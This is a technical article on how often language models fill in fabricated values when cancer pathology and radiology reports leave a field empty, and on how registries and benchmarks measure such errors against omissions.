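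An invented "HER2 negative" passes checks for implausible values, because most breast cancers are HER2 negative. Typing errors are often absurd, but language models produce likely text, so the values they invent tend to be ones a registrar would expect to see.

Official quality standards also limit blanks and impossible entries, but not plausible entries that are false. Under the CDC's *NPCR Standards*, a state registry's figures can appear in the national cancer statistics only if at most 3% of cases lack the patient's age, at most 3% lack the sex and at most 5% lack the race. At least 97% of records must also pass a standard set of edit checks. For its gold standard, NAACCR (2025) allows at most 2% missing values for age, sex or county and 3% for race.

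Completeness criteria could reward guessing. A registry missing race for 6% of its patients fails the CDC's criterion. If a model guesses race for a third of those patients, only 4% are missing and the registry passes, although its data are now worse.

Catching a plausible error requires a second source of information. The New York State Cancer Registry's check for errors in patients' sex uses first names, comparing the recorded sex with the most popular male and female names in each decade of birth. *Misclassification of sex in central cancer registries* describes trials of this check in Alabama, Alaska and Florida. Without it, staff have to review records by eye, which takes so much work that registries typically do it for only part of their data. HER2 status and tumour size have no second source as convenient as a first name, so someone has to go back to the report.

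SEER registrars entered results for PSA, the prostate cancer marker, as three digits with an unwritten decimal point, so 4.0 became "040". A registrar who entered "400" for 4.0 recorded a PSA of 40, which is a possible value, so a range check would not catch the error. In late 2014, a routine quality study found such errors in 18% of the entries that more than 800 registrars made for 57 test cases. The National Cancer Institute withdrew all PSA values from its research data. In The ASCO Post's *National Cancer Institute pulls PSA data from SEER* (2015), the urologist David Penson warned of major effects on research.

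Adamo and colleagues report that staff checked all 50,277 eligible prostate cancers from 2012 and found a decimal error in only 1.9%, far fewer than the quality study had suggested. Staff replaced a recorded PSA with "unknown" in 0.7% of cases, which is the closest human equivalent of a fabricated value. They found a value where the registry had "unknown" in 1.7%, so registrars left out a PSA more than twice as often as they recorded one without support.

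The effect on research was probably small. Corrections changed the stage of 419 men, or 0.8%, and Adamo and colleagues thought the errors were unlikely to have led to false findings. Errors could outnumber genuine values in a field that rarely has a value, but most men with prostate cancer have a PSA result. The audit mainly compared codes with the registrars' own text, so it would have missed a mistake that was in both.

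Even so, SEER took years to repair the data. It released corrected values for 2010 to 2013 in April 2016 and for the earlier years in April 2017. It also added an automatic check that compares the coded PSA with the text and sends any mismatch to a registrar. The corrections and the check were possible only because registrars had written down the evidence for each code. A registry that stores a model's answers without the supporting passages would have to return to the original reports to do the same.

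### What blanks cost

Blanks can also do harm. In *Prevalence of Missing Data in the National Cancer Database*, Yang, Khera and colleagues (2021) checked 63 fields for missing values in the records of more than 4 million patients diagnosed between 2006 and 2015. They compared survival between patients with complete records and those with at least one missing value.

| Cancer | Patients with a value missing | Two-year survival, complete records | Two-year survival, value missing |
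|---|---|---|---|
| Non-small cell lung | 71.0% | 51.6% | 33.2% |
| Breast | 54.7% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| Prostate | 39.7% | 95.6% | 91.0% |

A researcher who kept only the complete lung cancer records would put two-year survival at about 52%, when it was about 39% for all the patients. Part of the gap arises because patients with complete records had earlier disease, with 42% at stage I compared with 20% of the others. But even among patients whose disease had not spread to distant organs, two-year survival was lower for those with missing data, at 51.5% compared with 63.2%.

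Gaps in staging are a particular problem because so many analyses depend on stage. At least one staging field was missing for 35% of the lung cancer patients and 29% of the breast cancer patients. A risk score that combines several fields is even more easily affected by gaps. *Bias due to missing SEER data in D'Amico risk stratification* examines a prostate cancer grouping that needs the PSA, the tumour stage and the Gleason score (a measure of how abnormal the cells look), so one missing value is enough to leave a man out. The National Cancer Database does not report recurrence at all, partly because too many values are missing, according to the National Academies.

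Gaps in a registry are visible, but researchers do not always make use of this. *The role of national population-based registries in pancreatic cancer surgery research* reviewed 60 papers. Only 13 showed at least some of their missing data, and 17 excluded patients because key values were missing. That is poor practice, but a reader can at least ask about the missing data. Only one of the 60 papers mentioned the accuracy of the recorded values, and it gave no figure.

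An instruction to leave a field blank whenever there is any doubt would also distort a registry, particularly if the doubtful reports belonged to the sickest patients. Fabricated values are worse because, although they have the same causes as blanks, they are much harder to find and correct for.

### When an omission is the worse error

For some tasks, missing something does more harm than wrongly reporting it. Before anyone can fill in a patient's fields, the registry has to find out that the patient has cancer. Many registries do this by screening pathology reports for tumours that the law requires them to record. If a program wrongly flags a report, a registrar spends a minute or so reading and discarding it, but nobody reads a report that the program wrongly passes over, so the patient may never enter the registry.

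Staff and engineers at the British Columbia Cancer Registry in Canada agreed that their screening tool should raise as few false alarms as possible while keeping missed cases below 2% (Gondara, Arbour and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs*).

Missed cases also tend to cluster. *Completeness of Cancer Case Ascertainment in International Cancer Registries* cites a study which found that Sweden's well-established registry missed 3.7% of cases in 1998, apparently more often among elderly women. An analyst can't impute a patient who has no record in the registry, so incidence in that group looks lower than it is.

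Searching for trial participants is similar. Trial staff check each candidate before enrolling anyone, so a false match takes some of their time, while a missed match can deprive a patient of the chance of a treatment. A fabricated value can also cause a missed match. If the model enters "HER2 negative" for a patient whose result is pending, a search for HER2-positive patients will pass over her. If it had entered code 7, staff could at least have put her on a list to check later.

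In all these cases, it matters which outputs a person will look at again. In case finding, people review only the positives. In a finished registry, someone may search for the answer if a field is blank, but almost never if it is filled.

### Which tools registries have kept

Registries have strong reasons to automate because their data lag far behind diagnosis. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee built an extraction program called OncoIE for the SEER programme, and a user quoted by the laboratory says it has drastically cut the time pathology reporting takes.

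British Columbia has one of the better documented programmes. For an early system, engineers used two years of data that registrars had already validated, and the registry piloted it from September to November 2022, according to BC Cancer's *How AI is rewriting the story of cancer research*. Gondara and colleagues, who have since drawn lessons from four years of such projects, measure success mainly by the staff time saved. In a hypothetical example, a tool cuts the number of reports to be read from 1,400 to 1,100 and halves the reading time for each by highlighting the relevant sentences. This reduces the work from 1,400 minutes to 550, although registrars still read everything the tool flags.

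Several of their recommendations apply to invented values. They suggest automating only the fields or reports that a system handles well and leaving the rest to staff. They also advise against using a large language model where something simpler will do. A regular expression (a fixed search pattern) can return only text in the report, although it may pick the wrong measurement. A registry that does use a generative model can restrict it to highlighting sentences from the report.

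Gondara and colleagues call made-up facts a critical concern in healthcare, but they don't report how often their own systems produced them. They recommend that experts check a small sample before a system goes live and that audits follow about every six months, because the style and content of reports change over time. Hospitals that buy a system should demand a test on data like their own and make sure they can audit the system and have it retrained.

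Nebraska Medicine, a hospital group in Omaha, ended a pilot of AI for its cancer registry after accuracy levelled off at about 80%, Bruce (2026) reported in October in *The pilot we killed*. The group had experience with the technology, having built and deployed 25 generative AI tools of its own by March, according to healthsystemCIO's *Nebraska Medicine's Hasselberg Says Foundation Models Have Leveled the Playing Field* (2026).

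An accuracy of 80% is low for a registry whatever the errors are, but the figure doesn't distinguish between omissions, wrong values and invented ones. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how many fields the reports had no information for. On a form as sparse as the one in Turin, a program that left every field blank would be 96% accurate.

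## How is the ability to leave a field blank measured?

To measure how often a system invents values, an evaluator has to count the fields whose values are missing from the report separately from those whose values are present. Several recent evaluations of clinical extraction did not do this.

### From five outcomes to a score

The usual measures are all calculated from counts of the five outcomes. Suppose a model is asked to fill in 1,000 fields, and the reports give a value for 200 of them. For those 200, the model returns 170 correct values, 10 wrong values and 20 null answers. For the other 800, it returns 760 null answers and 40 fabricated values.

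| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate | Share of silent fields that get a value | 40 / 800 | 5% |
| Omission rate | Share of stated values that get a null answer | 20 / 200 | 10% |
| Recall | Share of stated values that the model returns correctly | 170 / 200 | 85% |
| Precision | Share of returned values that are correct | 170 / (170 + 10 + 40) | 77% |
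| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | | 81% |
| Accuracy | Share of all fields that are right | (170 + 760) / 1,000 | 93% |

F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two, so a system can't score well by being good at only one.

The names are not standard, and the same name can mean different things. In ordinary statistics, the "false positive rate" would be the fabrication rate. Sommer, Till and Matthes (2026), in *sebis at CRF Filling 2026*, report a false positive rate of 44.66% for their form-filling system, but their true positive, false positive and false negative rates add up to 100%, so they apparently left the correct null answers out of the denominator. In the example above, the same method would give 40 out of 240, or 17%, instead of 5%.

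### Why accuracy misleads on a sparse form

The 290 Turin notes and the form's 134 items make 38,860 entries, and the right answer is "unknown" for 96.38% of them. Kaczmarek and colleagues give enough detail about their pilot with Llama 3 8B to reconstruct most of the outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of all entries | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct null answer | 90.42% | 35,100 |
| Fabricated value | 5.96% | 2,300 |
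| Correct value | 1.57% | 610 |
| Wrong value or omission | 2.05% | 800 |

The model answered 92% of the entries correctly. A program that ignored the notes and always answered "unknown" would have been correct on 96%, so it would rank higher on accuracy even though it never extracts anything.

The fabrication rate is 5.96 / 96.38, or about 6.2%. Even at this rate, the model produced about eight invented values per note and only about two correct ones, because there are so many fields that the note doesn't mention.

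The model in Kaczmarek and colleagues' study answered "unknown" very often, but less often than it should have. The clinicians found a value for 3.62% of the entries, while the model returned one for at least 7.5%, more than twice as many. These figures conflict with the paper's description of the model as cautious and biased towards "unknown".

When a paper gives only the accuracy and the share of silent fields, a reader can still calculate limits for the fabrication rate. Labruna and colleagues tested two Google models, Gemma-3 27B and its medical version MedGemma-27B, on 857 further notes from the Turin hospital. Always answering "unknown" was right for 97.8% of the entries, and no set-up beat that. In one set-up, Gemma got 13.9% of the entries wrong. Only 2.2% of the entries had a stated value, so at least 11.7% of the entries must have been silent fields for which Gemma returned something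 other than "unknown". Its fabrication rate on silent fields was therefore at least 12%. For MedGemma's best set-up, which was 97.1% accurate, the same reasoning gives a rate between 0.7% and 3%.

### Micro-F1 and macro-F1

Researchers who compare form-filling systems usually report one or both of two versions of F1. For micro-F1, they pool all the entries. If every field gets exactly one answer, and "unknown" counts as an answer, micro-F1 equals accuracy. Each mistake counts as both a false positive for the answer the model gave and a false negative for the right answer, so precision and recall are equal.

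Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, such as "yes", "no" and "unknown". An answer that is correct for three notes therefore counts as much as one that is correct for three thousand.

| System on the Turin notes | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "unknown" | 0.963 | 0.353 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.920 | 0.548 |

On an item with three possible answers, the first system has an F1 of about 0.98 for "unknown" and 0 for each of the other two, so its macro-F1 is only 0.33, the average of the three.

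Macro-F1 distinguishes a system that finds something from one that finds nothing. In the larger Turin collection, always answering "unknown" scored 0.404 on macro-F1 and MedGemma scored 0.702, although MedGemma's micro-F1 was slightly lower. Labruna and colleagues therefore use macro-F1 as their main measure, and the CL4Health 2026 competition, in which Sommer and colleagues took part, ranked systems by it.

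But macro-F1 doesn't measure fabrication. Suppose 100 notes state "yes" for some item. One system returns "yes" for 50 of those notes and no others, so its precision is 100% and its recall 50%. Another returns "yes" for all 100 and also for 100 notes that don't mention the item, so its precision is 50% and its recall 100%. Both have an F1 of 0.67 for "yes", although the first invented nothing and half of the second's "yes" entries are made up.

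Macro-averaging can also hide a model's tendency to give a value too often. For Llama 3 8B, Kaczmarek and colleagues report a macro-averaged precision of 0.562 and recall of 0.569, and conclude that the model doesn't strongly favour either. When the actual values are pooled and "unknown" is left out, recall is 43% but precision is only 16–21%. The macro averages are higher because the model usually gets "unknown" right, and "unknown" has the same weight for each item as any real value.

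### Taking points off for invented answers

Another approach is to make an invented answer cost more than a missing one. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*, describe a competition for systems that turn hospital staff's questions into database queries. A fifth of the 1,167 test questions had no valid query, and systems could decline to answer. In the terms used for forms, their "reliability score" gives:

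- **+1** for a correct value or a correct null answer
- **0** for an omission
- **−c** for a wrong or fabricated value

The organisers choose the penalty *c* and average the points over all the questions. A system that never answers scores 20%, whatever *c* is.

The main ranking used a penalty of 10. The winning team scored 88.2% without the penalty and 81.3% with it, which implies that its system gave only 8 bad answers. The last team fell from 14.1% to −713%, which implies 849 bad answers. The choice of penalty can change the ranking. The fifth-placed team got more questions right than the sixth but gave 29 bad answers instead of 27, so a penalty of 13 would have reversed their order. Under the harshest setting, where *c* equals the number of questions, all eight teams scored worse than a system that never answers.

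The score also implies how sure a model should be before it fills in a field. Suppose the model has a candidate value, *p* is the chance that the report states this value, and otherwise the report is silent. If the model enters the value, it gains 1 point with probability *p* and loses *c* points with probability 1 − *p*, so it can expect

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

If it returns a null answer instead, it gets nothing when the value was there and 1 point when the report was silent, so it can expect 1 − *p*. Entering the value is better when

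*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 1 − *p*, which simplifies to *p* > (1 + *c*) / (2 + *c*).

The model should be more than 67% sure with *c* = 1, more than 83% sure with *c* = 4, and more than 92% sure with the competition's penalty of 10.

With no penalty, the threshold is 50%, because a null answer can still earn a point. The score is then the same as accuracy, so tuning a system for accuracy encourages it to enter any value that is more likely than not to be in the report. If the test leaves out the silent fields, there is no threshold, and even a wild guess is worth making.

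The confidence threshold for entering a value is lower when the report clearly contains the answer than when the answer may be missing. If a pathologist lists two measurements, for example, and the only doubt is which one is correct, a null answer scores zero either way. Entering the likelier value then raises the expected score when *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*), which is 50% for *c* = 1 and 80% for *c* = 4.

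Penalties do not solve the problem of sparse forms. On the Turin notes, a system that never answers would score 96.4% at any penalty, because nearly all the points come from correct null answers. With *c* = 4, Llama 3 8B would score between 60% and 68%, depending on how many of its unclassified errors were wrong values. To beat the system that never answers, a model must return more than 1 + *c* correct values for every fabricated one, even if it makes no other mistakes. Llama returned about one correct value for every four fabricated ones.

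The score also does not penalise omissions. This suits filling in a registry field better than searching for new cancer patients, where a missed case is the more serious error. Adapting the score to such a task would require penalising omissions too.

### Both kinds of question, and enough of them

Some tests contain only questions that the text can't answer. One of the nine tasks in *ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) consists of 1,500 such questions, and *ClinTraceBench* notes that a program that always declines to answer would score 100% on it. A low fabrication rate is therefore a good result only if the omission rate on similar, answerable questions is also low.

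Some scoring schemes unintentionally reward models for declining to answer. *Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) checked whether the passages that models cited supported their answers, but only for the questions a model had answered. Because a model could then score better by declining the hard questions, the paper added a separate F1 score for recognising unanswerable ones.

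RadQA, a set of questions about radiology reports, contains both answerable and unanswerable questions, but researchers have usually published a single F1 for it. A correct null answer scores 1, a fabricated answer or an omission scores 0, and any other answer is scored by its overlap with the right words. Sinha and McDonald recommend reporting the fabrication and omission rates alongside F1. The standard scoring program can report F1 separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. F1 on the unanswerable questions equals 1 minus the fabrication rate, but F1 on the answerable questions combines how often the model answers with how well its answers match the right words. A model that answers 90% of the answerable questions with an average overlap of 0.8 scores 0.72, and so does one that answers 80% of them with an average overlap of 0.9.

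The same problem arises when a new prompt changes the F1. Sinha and McDonald split the change into two parts. The first comes from the answerable questions that the model answered under both prompts, and shows whether it now picks out better words. The second comes from all the other questions, and reflects changes in when the model chooses to answer. They also check how any answers that the model stopped giving had scored under the old prompt, because a prompt that removes mostly good answers has not made the model usefully more careful.

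A test also needs many silent fields. If a model fills in none of them, a statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its true fabrication rate at about 3 divided by the number of fields, so with 300 fields the rate could still be as high as 1%. A rarely answered field can require a rate of about 0.1%, which would take about 3,000 silent fields with no inventions to confirm. This assumes the fields are independent, but one confusing report can cause several errors. Sinha and McDonald allow for this by resampling whole reports instead of single questions when they calculate margins of error.

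### Recognising a null answer

A scoring program has to recognise null answers, which models phrase in many ways. When Wang and colleagues rescored their results with a program that also accepted wordings such as "not measured", the share of correct null answers rose from 76% to 84% for models that read the full record, and from 54% to 79% for models that read a table of events. More than half of the apparent fabrications in the second group were therefore null answers in wordings the original program did not accept.

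A loose rule can cause the opposite error. *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction* (Jain, Annambhotla and colleagues, 2026) tested four small commercial models on 532 breast cancer pathology reports. It classed an output as "not reported" if it was blank or contained "not", "pending" or "skipped". Read literally, that rule would also class "not amplified", a negative HER2 result, as "not reported".

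They also recorded "not reported" when they could not parse a model's output for a field. This correctly counts as an error if the report gives the value, but if it does not, the model gets credit for a correct null answer because its output was unreadable. Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by giving the model a fixed list of answers that includes one exact null code, and by counting technical failures separately.

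### Why precision is a poor substitute

Jain and colleagues describe precision and recall as "indirect evidence" of how reliable the extraction was, but they did not measure fabrication directly. They suggest that a model with low precision, such as GPT-4o mini on HER2 (56% to 60% with the simplest prompts), may be more likely to produce false positives.

Low precision is a reason to look more closely, but it can come from misreading results as well as inventing them. A model that enters "negative" for HER2 loses precision both when the report calls the tumour HER2 positive and when the report gives no HER2 result. These errors may need different remedies.

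Precision also depends on what share of the test reports state the value. In the earlier calculation for rare fields, the same model would have a precision of 99% where half of the reports state the value, but only 66% where 2% do. A hospital could therefore get much lower precision on its own reports than the 99% in a published study of the same model. The fabrication rate applies more reliably to other sets of reports, although it too can change with their style. Precision is still useful to someone who already has a filled registry and wants to know what share of its entries are correct.

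### When the answer key is wrong

People who fill in forms by hand sometimes overlook a value. If the model finds it, the scoring program will count it as fabricated.

*A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)* (2026) describes a system that uses the model Qwen3-VL-32B and tests it on 2,073 Hungarian pathology reports. The reference standard, a database that clinical experts had filled in by hand, had large gaps. The T stage, which describes the size and extent of the main tumour, was missing for 1,136 patients, and CIDER proposed a value for 713 of them (62.8%). It also proposed values for 164 of the 1,588 missing N stages, which describe spread to the lymph nodes, and for 289 of the 316 missing tumour sizes.

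Nobody checked these values independently, and the accuracy figures, such as 95.6% for T stage, cover only the fields that the experts had filled in. If all 713 T stages that the system proposed for blank fields are in the reports, the experts overlooked about 43% of the stages they could have recorded, and the system invented none. If none of them are, the system's fabrication rate for T stage is 63%. The published results are compatible with either extreme. Reading a random 100 of the 713 reports would have been enough to estimate the share of proposed stages that are in the reports to within about 10 percentage points.

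CIDER also entered a sex for all 64 patients whose sex was missing from the database. The study suggests that when the report didn't state the sex, the model may have inferred it from the patient's first name, since Hungarian first names are usually specific to one sex. Whether an entry inferred this way counts as correct or fabricated depends on whether the form's rules allow such inferences.

In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to extract 61 fields from German notes on 100 men who had radiotherapy for prostate cancer. They compared the results with entries that nurses and doctors had already made in a study database. Among the 90 patients whose notes they used to develop the prompts, the model and the database both had a null answer for 8.4% of the entries. For another 6.8%, the model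 gave a value where the database had "unknown" or nothing. If all of those values were invented, the model fabricated an answer for 45% of the entries that were null in the database. The researchers checked some of the disputed values against the notes.

One of the worst fields was the date of the first ECOG score, a rating of how well a patient copes with daily life. The model gave a date for 24 patients who had none in the database, so all 24 looked like fabrications. But the database was incomplete, because the notes for 23 of these patients did contain a date. The model got 14 of those dates right and eight wrong, and for one it returned 1 January 1901, which appears to be the code for "unknown". The model gave a date when the note contained none for only one of the 24 patients.

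A medical physicist checked the routine entries for the ten patients in the final test against the notes and found that about 7.5% needed correcting. Some entries had the wrong value, and others were blank although the note gave a value. A model that made no errors would therefore have scored only about 92.5% against the original entries.

However, human omissions do not explain all of the model's extra values. Even when judged against the corrected entries, the model filled in more than half of the fields that should have been blank. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from ten patients and few blank fields, but it gives no reason to assume that a model's extra values are usually real.

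Gaps in the answer key do the most damage when the form is nearly full. Suppose that people overlook 5% of stated values, and that a model finds 95% of stated values and has a true fabrication rate of 1%. Out of 10,000 fields:

| | Reports answer 85% of fields | Reports answer 4% of fields |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks in the answer key | 1,925 | 9,620 |
| Real values that people missed and the model found | 404 | 19 |
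| Values that the model invented | 15 | 96 |
| Apparent fabrication rate | 22% | 1.2% |

The measured rate of invention is about 20 times too high on the full form, where nearly all the apparent inventions are real values, but almost right on the sparse form. The 6.2% for Llama 3 8B on the Turin notes is therefore unlikely to be much inflated by this problem. Oversights could account for all the model's extra values only if the clinicians had missed 62% of the values in the notes.

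## How often do current models invent a value when the report is silent?

In the most direct recent test, language models answered between 12% and 26% of the questions that a radiology report left unanswered. Rates in other studies range from below 1% to above 30%, but those studies used different tasks, texts and models. Several recorded only overall accuracy, which doesn't show how often a model filled in a value that the report did not give.

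### Thirteen models on radiology reports

Sinha and McDonald published that test in October 2026. They ran 13 models on the 614 test questions of RadQA, a collection of physicians' questions about intensive care patients' radiology reports. For 154 of the questions, the physicians who prepared the answer key had found no answer in the report.

Every model had to either copy the shortest passage that answers the question or mark the question as unanswerable. The table gives the fabrication rate for the 154 unanswerable questions and the omission rate for the other 460.

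| Model | Released | Fabrication rate | Omission rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 11.7% | 12.8% | 0.717 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 12.3% | 10.0% | 0.748 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | August 2025 | 13.0% | 15.0% | 0.681 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 15.6% | 8.3% | 0.738 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 15.6% | 13.5% | 0.701 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 16.2% | 5.7% | 0.714 |
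| GPT-OSS 20B | August 2025 | 16.2% | 14.1% | 0.669 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 16.9% | 9.6% | 0.701 |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 16.9% | 13.3% | 0.686 |
| Ministral 3 14B | December 2025 | 18.2% | 20.2% | 0.588 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 22.7% | 6.1% | 0.710 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 26.0% | 13.0% | 0.676 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 26.0% | 10.0% | 0.672 |

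Sonnet 4.5 answered 18 of the 154 unanswerable questions, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout answered 40 each. With so few questions, the margins of error are wide, at about 6% to 18% for Sonnet 4.5 and 9% to 25% for Opus 5. Only the last three models in the table were reliably worse than Sonnet 4.5, so the order of the other ten could easily be due to chance.

The newest models did not have the lowest fabrication rates. Opus 5 came out in July 2026, ten months after Sonnet 4.5, and fabricated slightly more often, but it had the lowest omission rate of all. Compared with Sonnet 4.5, it answered 7 more questions that had no answer and 33 more that did. Even if all 33 of those answers were right, Sonnet 4.5 would be the better choice for anyone who considers an invented value more than about five times as harmful as an omission.

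F1 does not reveal these differences. Llama 4 Maverick's F1 was within 0.01 of Sonnet 4.5's, but its fabrication rate was almost twice as high.

Physicians sometimes disagree about whether a report answers a question, so another doctor might accept some of the answers counted as false. No radiologist reviewed these answers. There is also no human fabrication rate for comparison, because the published human results on RadQA include only F1 and the share of exact matches.

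### The effect of examples in the prompt

Sinha and McDonald also ran every model with three longer prompts, each adding a worked example to the one before. The first added a question with an answer in the Findings section, and the second added one with an answer in the Impression. The third added an unanswerable question about stones in the gallbladder. The report in that example described a patient whose gallbladder had been removed and who had a stone in the bile duct, so the bile duct stone was a tempting wrong answer.

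| Examples in the prompt | Fabrication, average of 13 models | Omission, average of 13 models | Fabrication, Llama 4 Scout | Omission, Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 11.7% | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| One answerable | 18.3% | 10.8% | 40.3% | 5.4% |
| Two answerable | 17.1% | 10.5% | 34.4% | 4.8% |
| Two answerable, one unanswerable | 14.3% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 18.5% |

The averages moved by only a few points, but Llama 4 Scout's fabrication rate ranged from 12% to 40% on the same questions. It answered far more of both the answerable and unanswerable questions when given one answered example, and declined far more of both when given the unanswerable one.

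Across all 13 models, the unanswerable example reduced false answers by a net 55, with Scout accounting for 34. But the models also declined 272 answerable questions that they had answered before. About three-quarters of the withdrawn answers had overlapped at least half with the correct passage. The omission rate rose in 12 of the 13 models. The fabrication rate fell in only seven and rose slightly in four, including Claude Sonnet 5, where it went from 18.8% to 19.5%.

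With each of the longer prompts, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 fabricated values significantly more often than the best model, which was always an older Claude model (Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5). The newest Claude models' worse results are therefore probably not just chance, at least when the prompt contains examples. The prompts with examples all used the same set, though, and a different unanswerable question in that set might have had a different effect.

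### What "dissociation" means

Sinha and McDonald distinguish "answerability" (judging whether the report contains an answer) from "extraction" (finding the words that give it). They argue that a model can get better or worse at one without changing at the other.

The paper's clearest evidence comes from adding the unanswerable example. This lowered average F1 by 0.0126, entirely because it changed which questions the models answered. On questions the models answered both with and without the example, the quality of the chosen passages did not change.

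Across 52 reports that had both answerable and unanswerable questions, models were no less likely to give a false answer about a report when they had chosen unusually good passages from it. This evidence is weaker because each report had only about four answerable questions, so the measure is rough and could miss a modest link.

Sinha and McDonald discarded a model's answer unless enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question. This left the wording of the remaining answers unchanged and lowered the average fabrication rate by 4 percentage points, with no detectable change in F1.

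Across the 13 models, those with a higher F1 tended to fabricate less, partly because F1 gives credit for correct null answers. The correlation was −0.59, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When Sinha and McDonald calculated F1 from the answerable questions alone, the correlation shrank to −0.28, which could be chance.

If this is right, a hospital can't assume that a model that reads reports more accurately will also invent fewer values. It needs to measure accuracy and invented values separately, and measure both again whenever the prompt changes.

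### Forms filled from single reports

Studies of form filling are closer than RadQA to what a registry does, but their evidence on silent fields is thinner.

In February 2026, Hart and Bergamaschi published results for seven models on breast cancer pathology reports. Part of their test used 864 artificial text snippets, of which 419 contained no correct value for the requested field. Gemini 2.5 Pro made errors on 0.5% of these 419, or about two snippets. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, made errors on 4%.

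The text of the same paper reports 21 false positives for Gemini in the 864 cases. If all 21 came from silent snippets, its fabrication rate would be 5%, ten times the earlier figure. The two figures may measure different things. The only false positive that Hart and Bergamaschi show is the "Tumor is malignant" case described earlier, which was not a silent field, because their answer key expected a score.

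Even 5% could be too low an estimate for real reports, because the snippets that omit the value may have been easy. One of them contains nothing that a model could mistake for an answer, only a heading, a programmer's code for a missing value and the words "Some other free text".

The models did much worse on real reports. Clinical experts marked 6,651 values in 90 of them. Gemini extracted 87.7% of these correctly, compared with 97.8% of the values in the artificial snippets, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 90.2% to 61.8%. The experts did not mark which fields had no value in the report, so nobody knows how many values the models invented. The form has 229 fields, which leaves about 14,000 entries across the 90 reports without a marked value. If the reports gave no value for any of these, Gemini would add about 70 invented values to its 5,831 correct ones by filling in 0.5% of them, and about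 700 by filling in 5%.

In *Large Language Model Approach for Zero-Shot Information Extraction and Clustering*, Yamagishi, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) used a small Japanese version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, to extract tumour sizes from 135 Japanese CT reports, and compared it with a rule-based program. Nine radiologists had written the reports about the same 15 lung cancer patients.

| Outcome | Language model | Rule-based program |
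|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99 | 93 |
| Report gave no size, and the system invented one | 22 | 0 |
| Report gave no size, and the system entered a cancer stage | 1 | 0 |
| Report gave a size, and the system entered a wrong one | 8 | 3 |
| Report gave a size, and the system left the field empty | 5 | 39 |

The two systems were about equally accurate, and the difference between 99 and 93 was not statistically significant. But the language model's errors were mostly made-up sizes, while the rule-based program's were mostly missed sizes. Someone building a registry would have good reason to prefer the program, because missed sizes would be visible as blanks.

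Yamagishi and colleagues don't report how many of the 135 reports gave no size, but it was at most 93, because the rule-based program made 42 errors on reports that did give one. The model's fabrication rate was therefore at least 25%, and probably higher. Six patients had tumours that could not be measured, in most cases because they had grown into nearby tissue. If all nine reports on each of those patients omitted the size and no others did, 54 reports were silent and the rate was 43%.

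In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) had a clinical research assistant and three models each fill in 185 fields for each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The research assistant got 98.4% of the fields right, which is about three errors per report. The best model, GPT-OSS 20B, got 86.0% right, or about 26 errors per report. On a few reports, its accuracy fell below 65%.

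GPT-OSS 20B and the assistant made different kinds of mistakes. The model did well on dates (97% correct) and numbers (93%), but worse on free text (80%) and fields with a fixed list of options (77%), where it often left out findings or chose the wrong term. The assistant rarely misunderstood a report but sometimes broke the rules for data entry, for example by putting all three dimensions of a nodule into one field instead of three.

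Li and colleagues give no fabrication rate, and their scoring counts both an invented value and an omission as one wrong field. For some fields they also treated "not detected" and "not recorded" as the same answer, so a model that answered "not detected" when the report had no information would not have been marked wrong. The accuracy figures also need some caution, because the figures for the four types of field average about 78%, not 86%, when weighted by the number of fields.

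*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) describes a system that filled in forms from 199 clinical dictations. It returned 2,236 correct items and 608 that were not in the answer key, and it missed 485. About 21% of the items it returned were therefore extra, which gives a rough idea of how often the system returns too much.

Not all of the extra items were inventions. About a quarter of them (159) came from a mismatch that can occur even when the content is clinically correct. The model often recorded relevant information in a field that the annotators rarely used or applied more strictly. A registry would still have to correct such entries.

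### Whole records

Registrars usually work from a patient's whole chart, which gives a model more places to find an answer but also more text it could mistake for one. Wang and colleagues studied this effect with ClinTraceBench, a set of tests they published in September 2026. They took hospital data on 385 patients with diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease or heart disease, and had a language model turn each patient's data into a long conversation with a doctor, covering a median of ten visits.

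The 1,500 unanswerable questions are about facts that are in the patient's original data but not in the conversation. One, for example, is about the patient's potassium level on a particular date. This kind of gap is hard to recognise because the conversation may well contain potassium levels from other days.

Four models answered the questions from different versions of the history. The table gives their fabrication rates. The last column uses the looser scoring program, which accepts more wordings of a null answer.

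| What the model read | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All four, looser scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last visit only | 12% | 11% | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Full history | 30% | 30% | 9% | 25% | 16% |
| Five visits chosen by a search tool | 23% | 29% | 8% | 21% | 17% |
| A short summary | 20% | 22% | 6% | 26% | 12% |
| A table of events | 44% | 34% | 52% | 56% | 21% |

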